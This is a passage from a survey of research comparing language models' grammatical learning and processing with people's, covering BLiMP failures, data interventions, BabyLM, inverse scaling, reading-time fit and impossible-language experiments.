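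Familiar wording can also mislead recent models when there is no negation. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) tested them on riddles and on lookalike questions that contained no trick. Claude Opus 4.6 got 98.8% of the riddles right but only 30.1% of the lookalikes, often because it gave a clever answer where the obvious one was correct. GPT-5.4 got 91.1% of the riddles and 43.5% of the lookalikes. Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well on the lookalikes (91.1%) as on the riddles (97.8%), while its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got only 48.3% of the lookalikes. Claude Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic sells as a smaller model than Opus, was worse at the riddles but got 61.6% of the lookalikes right, about twice as many as Opus.

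## When scale leaves a construction unlearned, is the data or the model at fault?

A model's average score on a grammar test can rise while it keeps failing particular constructions. BLiMP, a widely used test of English grammar, has 67 sets of minimal pairs, with each set testing one grammatical pattern. A model passes a pair if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. In *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026) compared several models' averages with their scores on some of the hardest sets.

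| Model | Training tokens | BLiMP average | "Only … ever" | "It's herself who …" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 100 million | 74.8% | 20.9% | 37.2% |
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 10 billion | 80.1% | 57.8% | 36.2% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Over 15 trillion | 83.4% | 61.3% | 55.0% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | Over 15 trillion | 84.2% | 63.8% | 49.6% |

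The "only" set has pairs like "Only the guests who the chef knew had ever complained" and "The guests who only the chef knew had ever complained". The words are the same, but the second sentence is ungrammatical because "ever" needs a word such as "only" or "not" that applies to the whole sentence, and here "only" is inside the relative clause. The other set has pairs like "It's herself who Karen criticised" and "It's herself who criticised Karen". The first works because "herself" is the object, as in "Karen criticised herself". The second is ungrammatical, like "Herself criticised Karen".

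Random guessing would score about 50% on the "ever" pairs, so a score of 20.9% means that something biases the small GPT-2 towards the wrong sentence. In the "herself" pairs, the cause may be that a verb often comes straight after "who". Training GPT-2 on 100 times as much text fixed the problem with "ever" but not the one with "herself". Making Llama 3 almost nine times larger raised its average score by 0.8 points, but its scores fell on three of the four hard sets that Renduchintala and Bhatia list.

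### Adding examples

Such failures could come from too few examples or from a limit of the network. To find out which, Renduchintala and Bhatia took the nine sets on which the small GPT-2 scored below 50%. For each set, they had a larger model write documents in many genres, each containing a sentence of the target type. They replaced 1% of the 100 million training tokens with these documents, which added about 3,000 target sentences, and trained a new GPT-2 from scratch. As a control, they trained another with 1% synthetic text that did not target any construction.

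| Grammatical | Ungrammatical | Original | Control | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the guests who the chef knew had ever complained | The guests who only the chef knew had ever complained | 20.9% | 17.0% | 69.4% |
| Most guests were there laughing | There were most guests laughing | 23.4% | 12.6% | 51.8% |
| Anna knew what the man that left had taken | Anna knew that the man that left had taken | 23.8% | 24.6% | 41.2% |
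| Should Anna ever leave? | Anna should ever leave | 30.8% | 25.2% | 44.2% |
| It's herself who Karen criticised | It's herself who criticised Karen | 37.2% | 44.7% | 78.9% |
| Who did Anna's hugging Tom annoy? | Who did Anna's hugging annoy Tom? | 40.4% | 31.3% | 52.2% |
| Anna was reading which book? | Which was Anna reading book? | 45.3% | 44.6% | 63.2% |
| Which books did Anna read and Tom sell? | Which did Anna read books and Tom sell? | 46.5% | 40.7% | 62.4% |
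| The women who knew Tom hurt themselves | The women who knew Tom hurt himself | 49.0% | 50.4% | 46.0% |

Eight of the nine sets improved, but only four ended clearly above chance. Of the other four, two finished at about 52% and two stayed below 50%, so for these sets 3,000 examples weakened a wrong preference without establishing the right one. Renduchintala and Bhatia conclude that a lack of data was the main obstacle for all eight, which is more than these results support.

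The gains are more than noise, though. The researchers tested every model on all 67 sets, and on each of the eight that improved, the model with matching examples beat every model with other examples, sometimes narrowly. On the sentences about hugging, the best of the other models was less than three points behind. On the "only" set, the models with other examples scored between 26% and 45%, above the original 20.9%, so part of the jump to 69.4% may come from random differences between training runs or from something the constructions have in common.

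More surprisingly, a smaller dose of only about 30 examples, in text the model trained on 20 times, raised the score on "It's herself" from 37.2% to 72.3%. At that rate of 3 examples per 10 million tokens, Llama 3's 15 trillion training tokens would contain about 4.5 million examples. The real rate is surely much lower, but the training text must still contain far more than 30 such sentences, and the largest Llama scored no better than chance.

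So the number of examples cannot be the whole explanation, and their share of the text may matter more. Collecting more web pages adds sentences like "It's herself who Karen criticised" and phrases like "the woman who criticised Karen" in the same proportion as before. Adding a handful of examples of the first kind changes that proportion. The 20 repetitions may have helped too, and Renduchintala and Bhatia did not count how often the constructions occur naturally.

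The transformer architecture can learn to tell these sentences apart with 124 million parameters, at least in the four sets with clear success. On "It's herself", the 124-million-parameter model outperformed a Llama model more than 500 times its size, so Llama's failure there is not due to a lack of parameters.

The failure on the ninth set is weaker evidence, because the researchers tried one small model and at most 3,000 examples. They suspect that the noun next to the verb, "Tom" in the example, is too distracting. Larger systems can handle such distractions. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) included sentences like "The boy said the girl's dad likes himself", where "herself" would wrongly match the girl. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got over 90% of them right.

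### A rule or a template?

The added sentences followed the same patterns as the test sentences, so a model could have learned something much narrower than the grammar, such as that a noun follows "It's herself who". That rule would be enough to pass every pair in the set without learning whom "herself" refers to. A better test would pair "It's herself who Karen criticised" with "It's himself who Karen criticised".

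Renduchintala and Bhatia did not run that test, but their full results include a similar check on "ever". Another BLiMP set uses "not" instead of "only", with pairs like "The guests who the chef knew had not ever complained" and "The guests who the chef had not known had ever complained". The same principle applies, so if the 3,000 examples with "only" had taught it to the model, its score on this set should have risen too. The score was 49.4%, compared with 46.9% for the control and between 43% and 59% for the models given examples of other constructions.

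So for "ever", the model probably learned a pattern involving "only" rather than the wider rule that covers both words. This weakens the claim that better data gives a small model the grammar speakers have. It also shows why a higher score after adding examples is weak evidence of generalisation.

### Taking a construction away

Removing a construction from the training text is a stricter test. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, did this with phrases like "a beautiful five days", which are odd because "a" normally goes with a singular noun and "five days" is plural. They found 2,448 sentences containing such phrases in a collection of 100 million words, about 0.02% of the total. They replaced these with enough other sentences to keep the amount of text the same, then trained models from scratch.

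To pass a test item, a model had to score "a beautiful five days" above four faulty versions: "a five beautiful days", "beautiful five days", "a five days" and "a beautiful days". The score for a phrase of n tokens was

(1/n) × ln(probability from the model / probability from word frequencies alone)

This stops a version from winning just because it is shorter or has commoner words.

Models trained on the construction passed 70% of the items, and models trained without it passed 47%. Ranking the five versions at random would put the correct one first 20% of the time. Misra and Mahowald put chance at 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent even though all four involve the same correct phrase. The 47% is well above both figures. Simple models that only count sequences of two or four words scored 0%.

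A model's success on a construction is the cleanest kind of evidence against memorisation when researchers have removed every sentence containing that construction from its training data. Searching the data for copies of a test item can miss paraphrases, but this removal leaves the model no equivalent sentence to remember.

The method depends on a good filter. In a sample checked by hand, the filter found 17 of 18 cases. At that rate, it would leave about 140 in the text. To test how much models could learn from such leftovers, Misra and Mahowald added 300 phrases with scrambled word order to the training text, and the models hardly learned from them. Models might learn more from real leftovers than from scrambled phrases, since the rest of English supports the real ones.

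Another comparison also shows that a construction gets support from the rest of the language. The researchers replaced all the original phrases with versions like "five beautiful a days". Models that had read thousands of these versions passed 37% of the tests on them, while models that had never seen the real construction passed 47% of the tests on it.

Misra and Mahowald then also removed related phrases to find out which ones had helped. Removing "a few days", along with sentences like "Five miles is a long way" that treat a plural amount as one thing, made the unseen construction much less probable. Removing "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference, although it looks most like the target.

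Some of the help came from shallower patterns. In the training text, adjectives were about 15 times as likely as numbers to follow "a" or "an", which favours "a beautiful five" over "a five beautiful". When the researchers evened out those frequencies, the models got worse, and so did a model that only counts four-word sequences. Part of the 47% therefore comes from a simple preference about neighbouring words. The models are still generalising, but not all of what they learn is grammar in the linguist's sense.

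Among the models trained on the construction, those whose examples used many different adjectives and nouns extended it to new phrases more readily than those trained on about as many examples with less varied wording.

### Which sentences do the teaching?

Other researchers have tested many of the constructions in BLiMP with filtered-corpus training, which removes a construction from the training data. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports that accuracy usually fell only a little, and concludes that the models' success "cannot be attributed solely to memorisation". Transformers predicted text better than LSTMs, an older type of network, but the two generalised about equally well from the remaining data.

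Filtering shows that other sentences must be helping, but not which ones. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) searched for them without guessing in advance which they would be. They trained small models on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences. For each of 15 constructions, they estimated how much every training sentence pushed the model towards the right choices on BLiMP. They set aside direct examples of the construction, removed the 60,000 most helpful of the other sentences, and retrained the model.

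This lowered accuracy more than removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for all 15 constructions and in all five versions of the model. The median extra drop was about 12 percentage points. One helpful sentence was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves", which helped with pairs like "A lot of patients who can sell some couch didn't investigate themselves" and the same sentence ending in "itself". The ESPN sentence has no relative clause, but it links "themselves" to a plural subject. In general, the helpful sentences shared structure with the target construction much more than they shared words.

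The models' performance on some constructions depended on a narrow range of training sentences. They scored 82% on one set involving "only", but removing the helpful sentences lowered their score by 42 points more than removing random ones did. Learning can therefore be fragile even when the score is good. The largest losses were mostly on constructions that the models had barely learned, where the sentences may have supported a surface habit rather than a rule. Dai and colleagues also did not check a sample by hand, so the filters may have missed some direct examples.

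Not every attempt to show indirect learning succeeds. Dai and colleagues describe the generalisation found in *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) as weak, and list other constructions where it fails. But in some experiments, models learn a construction even after examples of it are removed from the training data. Those results are hard to reconcile with the idea that more text helps only by supplying answers to recall.

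### Word order or sentence structure?

The most studied case of indirect learning is the English yes-or-no question. English forms these questions by moving the main clause's auxiliary to the front, but some of Zhao and colleagues' networks moved the first auxiliary in the sentence instead. Linguists call the English rule hierarchical because it depends on sentence structure, and the first-auxiliary rule linear because it depends only on word order.

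McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2018), in *Revisiting the poverty of the stimulus*, trained networks to turn statements into questions using only examples that fitted both the hierarchical rule, which moves the main auxiliary, and a rule that moves the first auxiliary. They tried six designs of recurrent network, which reads one word at a time, each from 100 random starts. Only one design showed a strong preference for the hierarchical rule, and most of the LSTMs moved the first auxiliary nearly every time. But when the auxiliaries agreed with their subjects, as in "the walrus does" and "the walruses do", all six designs chose the main auxiliary more often. Agreement gave the networks an extra clue about structure, although it did not directly show which auxiliary to move.

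Later work traced much of the failure to how the networks were trained. McCoy and colleagues had trained theirs only to produce the question from the statement. *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) compared five training objectives for transformers. Only next-token prediction, which also requires the network to predict the statement itself, consistently led to hierarchical rules. Transformers trained this way averaged about 75% on English questions, and some runs reached 100%. A recurrent network also improved with this objective.

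Ahuja and colleagues think transformers learn the hierarchical rule because it gives a simpler account of all the words together, even if the linear rule is simpler for the auxiliary alone. In tests with artificial grammars, transformers tended to learn the hierarchical rule when a hierarchical grammar was the simpler description of the data.

Partway through training, a network that scored 30% contained one set of attention heads that followed the hierarchical rule and scored 100% on its own, and another that followed the linear rule and scored 0%. Both sets remained through the rest of training. When the researchers added training examples that only the hierarchical rule could explain, they could no longer find the linear heads, so here, too, the choice of data determined what the network learned.

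Those sentences were artificial ones about walruses and newts, and real speech to children helped less. In *How poor is the stimulus?* (2023), Yedetore, Linzen and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs to predict the next word on 9.6 million words from conversations with children. They then gave the models six ways to turn "The dog who has seen a boy did try" into a question. The correct one is "Did the dog who has seen a boy try?" The models most often chose the pattern in "Has the dog who has seen a boy try?", and over 70% of the time they chose a version based at least partly on word order. The same models did well on most other grammar tests.

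### A child's worth of text

Yang and colleagues collected estimates that a child hears between 6 million and 60 million words by age five. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, Llama 3 was trained on nearly 200,000 times as many words as the upper estimate. The language also differs. Yedetore and colleagues note that sentences average 25 words in Wikipedia, compared with five in recorded speech to children.

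Since 2023, researchers have competed in the BabyLM Challenge to train the best model on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. The winners of the first round beat Llama 2 on the competition's own tests, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). The training text only loosely resembled the language children encounter, since only 39% of the text in the first collections was developmentally plausible, according to *BabyBabelLM* (2025).

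By the third BabyLM Challenge, 29 million of the 100 million words were speech to children, and most of the rest came from stories, subtitles, conversations and Simple English Wikipedia. The organisers also limited models to the equivalent of ten passes through the text, because children do not hear everything dozens of times (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). Entries beat the organisers' models in the track with 10 million words and in a track where a larger model gave feedback, but not in the main track with 100 million words, where the models to beat included the previous year's winner.

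Many teams tried presenting text in an order meant to help the model learn, but changes to the architecture or the training objective worked better. Adding pictures has been disappointing, and no entry in the 2024 competition beat the organisers' models for text and images. The models learned too little from 100 million words to be tested reliably with prompts, so the organisers still had to fine-tune them for some tasks.

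*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese in the 2026 competition. In the 100-million-word track, an entry described in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) beat the organisers' GPT-2 on eight of nine benchmarks. Its score on a test of everyday knowledge was the best in the track but only 59.5%, where guessing would give about 50%. Models seem to learn much more about grammar than about the world from a child-sized amount of text.

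### Is needing more text a difference in kind?

Models can learn much of English grammar without trillions of tokens. The small GPT-2 averaged 74.8% on BLiMP after training on 100 million tokens, and Llama 3, a far larger model trained on 15 trillion, scored only about nine points higher. The harder cases are constructions for which children rarely hear direct evidence. Linguists have long used these to argue that some knowledge of grammar is inborn.

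Yang and colleagues tested several of these. They trained transformers on collections of up to 100 million words, the smaller of which were mostly transcribed speech, and compared the results with published experiments on children. The "herself" row covers sentences like the one about the girl's dad.

| Construction | Younger children | Older children | 10 million words | 50 million words | 100 million words | Original GPT-2, 40 GB of web text |
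|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 38% (3 to 4½ years) | 80% (4½ to 6) | 55.0% | 54.1% | 51.9% | 78.7% |
| "Himself" and "herself" | 57.5% (4 to 4½) | 89.4% (6 to 6½) | 53.4% | 62.1% | 73.1% | 77.5% |

Training on ten times as much text did not improve the models' performance on questions, while children improved enormously within a couple of years. Removing the few sentences that directly favoured the right rule made no consistent difference either. Yet the original GPT-2, which has the same architecture but was trained on far more text written for adults, scored about as well as the older children. Yang and colleagues say the models level off at about 75% on "herself". The score was still rising at 100 million words, but GPT-2's 77.5% suggests they may be right.

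The percentages for children and models are not directly comparable. Children acted out sentences or produced their own, while the models only had to choose between two sentences, where guessing would score 50%. Children also learn from more than words, though Yang and colleagues point out that blind children learn language without seeing what people are talking about.

If a model needs more text than a person to reach the same judgments, this suggests that it learns differently. That is a qualitative gap, even though needing more text does not make the resulting ability different in kind. Renduchintala and Bhatia repaired some of GPT-2's failures by adding examples, so in that sense the data was at fault. But if a child learns the same construction without the extra examples, the failure also depends on how the model learns.

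Futrell and Mahowald warn against assuming that language models must always need as much data as current ones do. The BabyLM results partly support them, since better training methods have helped models learn more from the same number of words. The work on questions offers similar support, since changing the training objective led networks to learn a different rule.

Nobody has yet found a change that makes models learn the hardest constructions as efficiently as children do. Yang and colleagues tried three changes when training models on 10 million words: training first on an artificial nested language, guiding the model's attention with grammatical analyses of the sentences, and limiting its memory early in training, as a young child's is limited. The last two improved scores on general grammar tests, but on the constructions that children learn from little evidence, the gains were smaller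 and varied by construction. Guiding attention helped with questions and with "herself", but not with the limits on which words a question can ask about. Combining the other two methods worked better for those limits.

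## Do models become less like people as they grow larger?

On some tasks, larger models score lower than smaller ones, which researchers call inverse scaling. If the score falls at first and then recovers in still larger models, the scaling is U-shaped. A model's score can fall even as the model becomes more like people. On garden-path sentences, for example, larger Qwen models gave more wrong answers than small ones, which brought them closer to human readers.

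### Few squirrels gather nuts

Michaelov and Bergen (2023), in *Rarely a problem?*, tested 22 models with up to 175 billion parameters on 960 sentences like these:

- Most squirrels gather nuts / nails.
- Few squirrels gather nuts / nails.

They checked which of the two final words each model gave the higher probability. After "most", the right choice is "nuts". After "few", they counted "nails" as right, because people agree that few squirrels gather nails but not that few gather nuts.

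With small exceptions, the larger models did better after "most" and worse after "few". Even the best model got both versions of a sentence right only about 5% of the time, and size had no clear effect on this rate. The larger models had apparently learned more about what squirrels gather, which helps after "most" and hurts after "few".

The sentences came from a 2010 experiment by Urbach and Kutas, who measured a brain response called the N400. It occurs 300 to 500 milliseconds after a word and is smaller when the word is expected. "Crops" produced a smaller N400 than "worms" even after "few farmers grow", although the participants judged "few farmers grow crops" to be less plausible than "few farmers grow worms". So the larger models matched people's immediate reactions more closely and their considered judgments less closely.

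The scoring is strict. Hardly anyone would write "Few squirrels gather nails", and "Few squirrels gather nuts" could continue with "in the spring", so even a perfect predictor of human writing might give "nuts" a higher probability. Michaelov and Bergen tried to fix this by adding a full stop after the last word, but larger models still did worse overall. As in the tests of negation, a model also gets no credit if "few" makes "nuts" much less probable but still more probable than "nails".

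It is unclear whether later models reversed the trend. With the full stop added, the largest GPT-3 and InstructGPT models did slightly better than the next largest, which could be noise or the start of a U-shaped curve. As Michaelov and Bergen note, Wei and colleagues found U-shaped scaling on other tasks in 2022, using larger models than Michaelov and Bergen could test. More recent results on negation are mixed. Larger Gemma 3 models handled "not" better, but GPT-5.6 Luna still ignored it about half the time.

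### Better predictions, worse fit to reading times

People slow down when they reach an unexpected word. Psychologists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal:

surprisal = −ln p(word | all words before it)

This is the same penalty that a model pays in training, so a model with a lower loss assigns lower surprisal on average. To find out how well a model's surprisal explains reading times, researchers take three steps:

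1. They fit a statistical model that predicts reading times from simpler facts, such as the length of each word and its position in the sentence.
2. They add the language model's surprisal and fit the statistical model again.
3. They calculate how much the log-likelihood has increased, meaning the logarithm of the probability that the statistical model gives to the reading times people actually produced.

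Early studies, mostly of small models, found that better predictors of text also fitted human reading times better. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit…?*, found the opposite in 17 models from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They compared the models with the reading times of 181 people who read stories one word at a time and the eye movements of 10 people who read newspaper editorials. In every family, the smallest model fitted best on both datasets, and the fit worsened with each increase in size.

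Oh and Schuler then looked for the words responsible. The statistical models predicted that people would read nouns, adjectives and especially names faster than they did, and this error grew with the size of the language model.

Suppose a politician's surname appears in a story. A small model gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000, a surprisal of 9.2. A large model, trained on far more text about politics, gives it 1 in 50, a surprisal of 3.9. If each unit of surprisal adds 5 milliseconds to reading time, the small model predicts a delay of 46 milliseconds and the large one 20. A reader who has barely heard of the politician will slow down more as the small model predicts. The statistical model can compensate with a longer delay for each unit of surprisal, but it will then predict too much slowing at words like "could" and "and", which Oh and Schuler also found.

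Later work by Oh and colleagues supports this explanation. In 2024 they linked the poor fit to rare words, which larger models predict too well. In 2025 they found that the poor fit persisted when the models' training text did not include the passages people had read, so memorisation of those passages does not explain it.

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, offer another explanation, based on how quickly people read. Readers usually look at a word for less than 250 milliseconds, and their brains have to start planning the next eye movement well before it happens. That leaves too little time to fully work out how the previous words fit together. Reading times may therefore depend mostly on simple statistics, such as how common a word is and how often it follows the word before it. As language models improve, their predictions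 move away from those statistics.

They tested this with the eye movements of 470 people and ten Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Word frequencies and counts of word pairs tracked reading times better than counts of longer sequences did. The Pythia models fitted reading times best at about the point in training when their surprisal was closest to these simple counts. An earlier study found the best fit after about 2 billion training tokens, less than 1% of the total.

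The two explanations are hard to separate, because a model that learns more than simple counts will usually predict rare words better too. If Michaelov and Levy are right, though, eye movements reflect an early and rather shallow stage of reading, while a large model's predictions use everything in the preceding text. The worsening fit would then show less about language ability than it seems to.

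The difference between people and models is even clearer when they read the same text twice. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times* (2024) reports that when a model has the first copy of a text in its context, its surprisal for the second copy is close to zero and no longer helps predict how long people spend on each word. The model can still access the first copy, whereas people have to rely on memory.

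### A detective novel is an exception

Most of this evidence comes from English. In *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Chinese models of five sizes from scratch on the same 30 billion tokens, so size was the only planned difference between them. They compared the models' surprisal with the eye movements of people reading three kinds of Chinese text. The table shows how much surprisal improved the prediction of total reading time per word, averaged over the later part of training. The figures depend on how much data each collection contains, so they are comparable only within a row.

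| Text | 14 million parameters | 70 million | 160 million | 410 million | 1.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective novel | 1,216 | 2,219 | 2,506 | 2,610 | 2,642 |
| News | 365 | 488 | 508 | 396 | 396 |
| Encyclopedia-style passages | 100 | 103 | 100 | 68 | 28 |

Larger models fitted people's reading times better on the novel and much worse on the encyclopedia-style passages. On news, the largest model fitted total reading time slightly better than the smallest did, but its fit to the length of the first glance at each word was 42% lower.

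Simple word statistics do not fully explain the difference between the novel and the news. In the largest model, the resemblance to counts of three-word sequences fell from its peak by the same amount on both, yet the fit to total reading time fell by 3% on the novel and 24% on the news. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the type of text may matter, but they had only one novel, so something else unusual about that dataset could be responsible. Their results rule out a general law that larger models fit human reading less well, at least up to 1.4 billion parameters.

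### Can models learn impossible languages?

People who know a language well still read unfamiliar names slowly, so a model's poor fit to reading times might reflect its knowledge of the world more than its grammar. Impossible languages test more directly whether the same grammars are easy for models and people to learn. These artificial languages have rules that no human language is thought to have, such as placing a word a fixed number of words from the verb. Noam Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull wrote in 2023 that language models are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". Others have argued that models learn possible and impossible languages equally well and so cannot explain how children learn language.

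Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024), in *Mission*, pointed out that these critics cited only one experiment, on an older type of network. They tested the claim by changing the sentences in the BabyLM collection according to various rules and training GPT-2 small from scratch on each version, five times per language. For "He cleans his very messy bookshelf", the rules work roughly as follows:

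- **Shuffling** changes the order of the tokens. The order can be random every time, or the same for all sentences of equal length. A milder version puts every second token first and the rest after them.
- **Reversal** turns the whole sentence around, or only the part after a randomly placed marker.
- **Counting** removes the "-s" from "cleans" and puts a marker for singular or plural four words or four tokens later. In the comparison language, the marker comes straight after the verb.

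The models always had the lowest perplexity on the version closest to English. Random shuffling was hardest, followed by the fixed shuffles, while reversal and counting made much less difference. The models trained on the counting languages learned to expect the markers in the right places, but less reliably than the model whose markers followed the verb.

Random shuffling is poor evidence of a preference for human languages, because even a perfect predictor would have a higher loss on shuffled text than on the original. Ten different words can appear in about 3.6 million orders, and no learner can predict which one a shuffle will produce. The fixed rules are a much better test. Each changed sentence corresponds to exactly one original sentence and is just as probable as that original, so a perfect predictor would have the same average loss on both versions. If GPT-2 does worse on the changed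 version, it must be because of the way it learns.

Kallini and colleagues think this is because GPT-2 learns most easily from words that are close together, and words that depend on each other are usually close together in human languages. This would explain why fixed shuffles, which scatter those words, are so much harder to learn than reversal, which keeps neighbours together.

Hunter (2025), in *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones*, argues that a flaw in the earlier study's most important comparison undermines its conclusion. In the counting experiment, a marker directly after the verb is easier to predict than one four words away, whether or not the rule involves counting. A fairer comparison would use a marker equally far from the verb but placed according to sentence structure, for example at the end of the phrase that follows the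 verb.

### Do the results hold in other languages?

*Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, a small study from 2026, also found that GPT-2 learned the original language better than altered versions. GPT-2 small reached a loss of 0.83 on natural language, 1.63 with an artificial rule for negation and 1.81 with reversed text. The gap for reversal is far larger than the one Kallini and colleagues found, and it is hard to know why with only one training run for each language.

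Tests on more languages have given less clear results. *Anything Goes?* (2025) found that GPT-2 small tended to learn real languages better than impossible ones, but its perplexity was lower on some impossible languages than on some real ones. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) compared each language with its own impossible versions and found no consistent boundary between them. Models often did better on the impossible version.

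Critics and supporters also interpret the same gaps differently. *Large language models are not about natural language* (2025) discounts random shuffling and describes the differences for more structured languages as minimal or absent. This description is roughly fair for counting and reversal, but it overlooks the large gaps for fixed shuffles. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) argues that if models learn even some impossible languages, this counts against them as theories of human learning.

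To measure whether models are like people, researchers would need to know how quickly people learn the same languages, and neither side has that data. Leivada and colleagues point out that linguists have no solid theory of which grammars are impossible, so the ranking used by Kallini and colleagues is arbitrary. The main evidence from people is that the brain's language areas become less active when people process rules of this kind.

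### Does the gap disappear in larger models?

Kallini and colleagues tested only GPT-2 small. Jia, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Scaling Makes It Possible* that models with billions of parameters learn impossible languages almost as well as English. They trained GPT-2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 models on about 10 million words changed by the same kinds of rules. The table shows how much higher each model's perplexity was on the impossible language than on the matching version of English.

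| Rule | GPT-2, 0.1 billion | Llama, 1 billion | Llama, 3 billion | Qwen, 0.5 billion | Qwen, 7 billion | Qwen, 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every second token first | 30.3% | 17.0% | 15.0% | 13.3% | 12.1% | 10.1% |
| Fixed shuffle | 58.3% | 39.3% | 36.6% | 21.8% | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| Random shuffle | 83.9% | 88.2% | 91.8% | 33.6% | 39.4% | 39.3% |
| Partial reversal | 9.9% | 7.6% | 6.9% | 5.5% | 4.7% | 2.9% |
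| Marker four words later | 32.9% | 14.5% | 13.2% | 2.2% | 2.0% | 1.2% |

The gaps are much smaller in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen than in GPT-2, except for random shuffling. But most of this difference is between model families rather than sizes. The smallest Qwen has half as many parameters as the smaller Llama, yet its gap is smaller in every row. Within the Qwen family, making the model 28 times larger reduced the gap for "every second token first" only from 13.3% to 10.1%. The gap for fixed shuffles did not shrink between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters and fell only in the 14-billion-parameter model. Jia and colleagues give no error bars, so it is hard to tell whether such small changes are real.

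Prior training is a more likely reason for the difference between GPT-2 and the others. The Llama models had already been trained on 9 trillion tokens and the Qwen models on 18 trillion, while Kallini and colleagues trained their GPT-2 models from scratch. A model already trained on English can use what it learned about words and topics, and only has to learn how the new rule rearranges the words. An English speaker who practises writing sentences backwards has a similar advantage, so their success wouldn't show that a child could learn backwards English as a first language.

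The perplexities are also hard to compare. The Qwen model with half a billion parameters had a perplexity of 2.71 on ordinary English, while the Llama model with 3 billion had 4.40. The smaller model is unlikely to be that much better at predicting English, so differences in how the models split text into tokens, or in how the researchers processed the text, probably affected the figures.

Whether the gap grows or shrinks with model size depends on how it is measured. GPT-2's loss on "every second token first" is 0.26 higher than its loss on English, an increase of 8%. The largest Qwen's loss rises by only 0.10, but its English loss is much lower, so the percentage increase is slightly larger, at 11%.

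The growing gap for random shuffling, by contrast, is what we should expect, because better models predict ordinary English better but can never learn to predict a random order. Jia and colleagues attribute the gap to the loss of meaning, since nobody can recover who did what from a shuffled sentence. But the unpredictable order would raise perplexity whether or not the model used meaning.

They also argue that larger models rely more on meaning and less on grammar, based partly on the finding that disabling one layer did less damage in larger models. But larger models usually have more layers, so each one may simply matter less.

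The study therefore shows that large models already trained on English can adapt to many impossible versions of it, and that larger ones adapt somewhat better. It does not show that larger models would learn impossible languages from scratch as easily as human languages. To test that, researchers would need to repeat the experiment by Kallini and colleagues with several larger models, each trained only on the language being tested.

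### Who did what to whom, in the brain

Brain scans are another way to compare how people and models represent sentences. In *When word order matters* (2025, revised 2026), Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki scanned 30 people while they read 108 sentences. Some pairs of sentences used the same words in different roles, such as "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment".

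For each pair of sentences, they calculated how similar the two patterns of brain activity were and how similar a language model's internal representations were, then measured the correlation between the two sets of similarities. On the 918 pairs that shared many words, the average correlation in the brain's language areas was −0.045 for five transformer models. It was 0.070 for a system that compared the doer, the action and the other roles separately, and −0.204 for one that ignored word order. The transformers' representations of sentences with swapped roles were too similar.

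GPT-4 can evidently tell who did what, even if the sentence representations of the five transformers do not resemble brain activity. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of the same pairs, its ratings had a correlation of 0.838 with people's ratings, the highest of any system in the study. The role-based system also relied on GPT-4 to identify the roles.

The brain scans are also a difficult standard to meet. Even people's similarity ratings had almost no correlation with the brain data, which surprised Fodor and colleagues. They suspect the different tasks may be partly responsible, since the people in the scanner read one sentence at a time while a separate group compared pairs. The study also did not vary model size, so it shows a difference between people and some models but not whether scaling increases it.

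### Why better models can be less like people

In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026) reviews several comparisons and concludes that models often match or exceed people on language tasks while processing language differently. In one experiment, Jang and colleagues asked people and models to rate how natural sentences sounded. Without a picture, the best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.89. Adding a picture barely affected people's ratings but pushed the models' ratings towards the middle of the scale. Lappin suggests that people filter out the picture, while models keep it as part of the context.

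Lappin also describes a comparison of human and model stories about sequences of film images. The human stories scored 0.50 for coherence, and those of five models scored between 0.32 and 0.45. The human stories were also much less predictable, with a perplexity of 13.6 when measured with one model, compared with 3.1 to 4.3 for the models' stories. Lappin takes this as a sign of human originality, but models are trained to favour probable words, so their stories would be predictable in any case. Neither experiment isolates the effect of size.

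Memory is a more promising explanation for the effects of scale. Lappin cites Oh and Linzen, who argued in 2025 that perfect access to a long stretch of text lets models do better than people on many language tasks. Larger models also retain more facts from training. Both advantages help models predict text, and training rewards correct predictions whether or not a human reader could have made them.

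In the example of the politician's surname, a typical reader might expect the name with a probability of 1 in 10,000. A very small model might give it 1 in 100,000, a larger one 1 in 10,000 and a still larger one 1 in 50. Prediction improves with each increase in size, but the model becomes less like the reader after the first. This could explain why early studies of weaker models found that better prediction went with a better fit to reading times, while later studies of stronger models found that it went with a worse fit.

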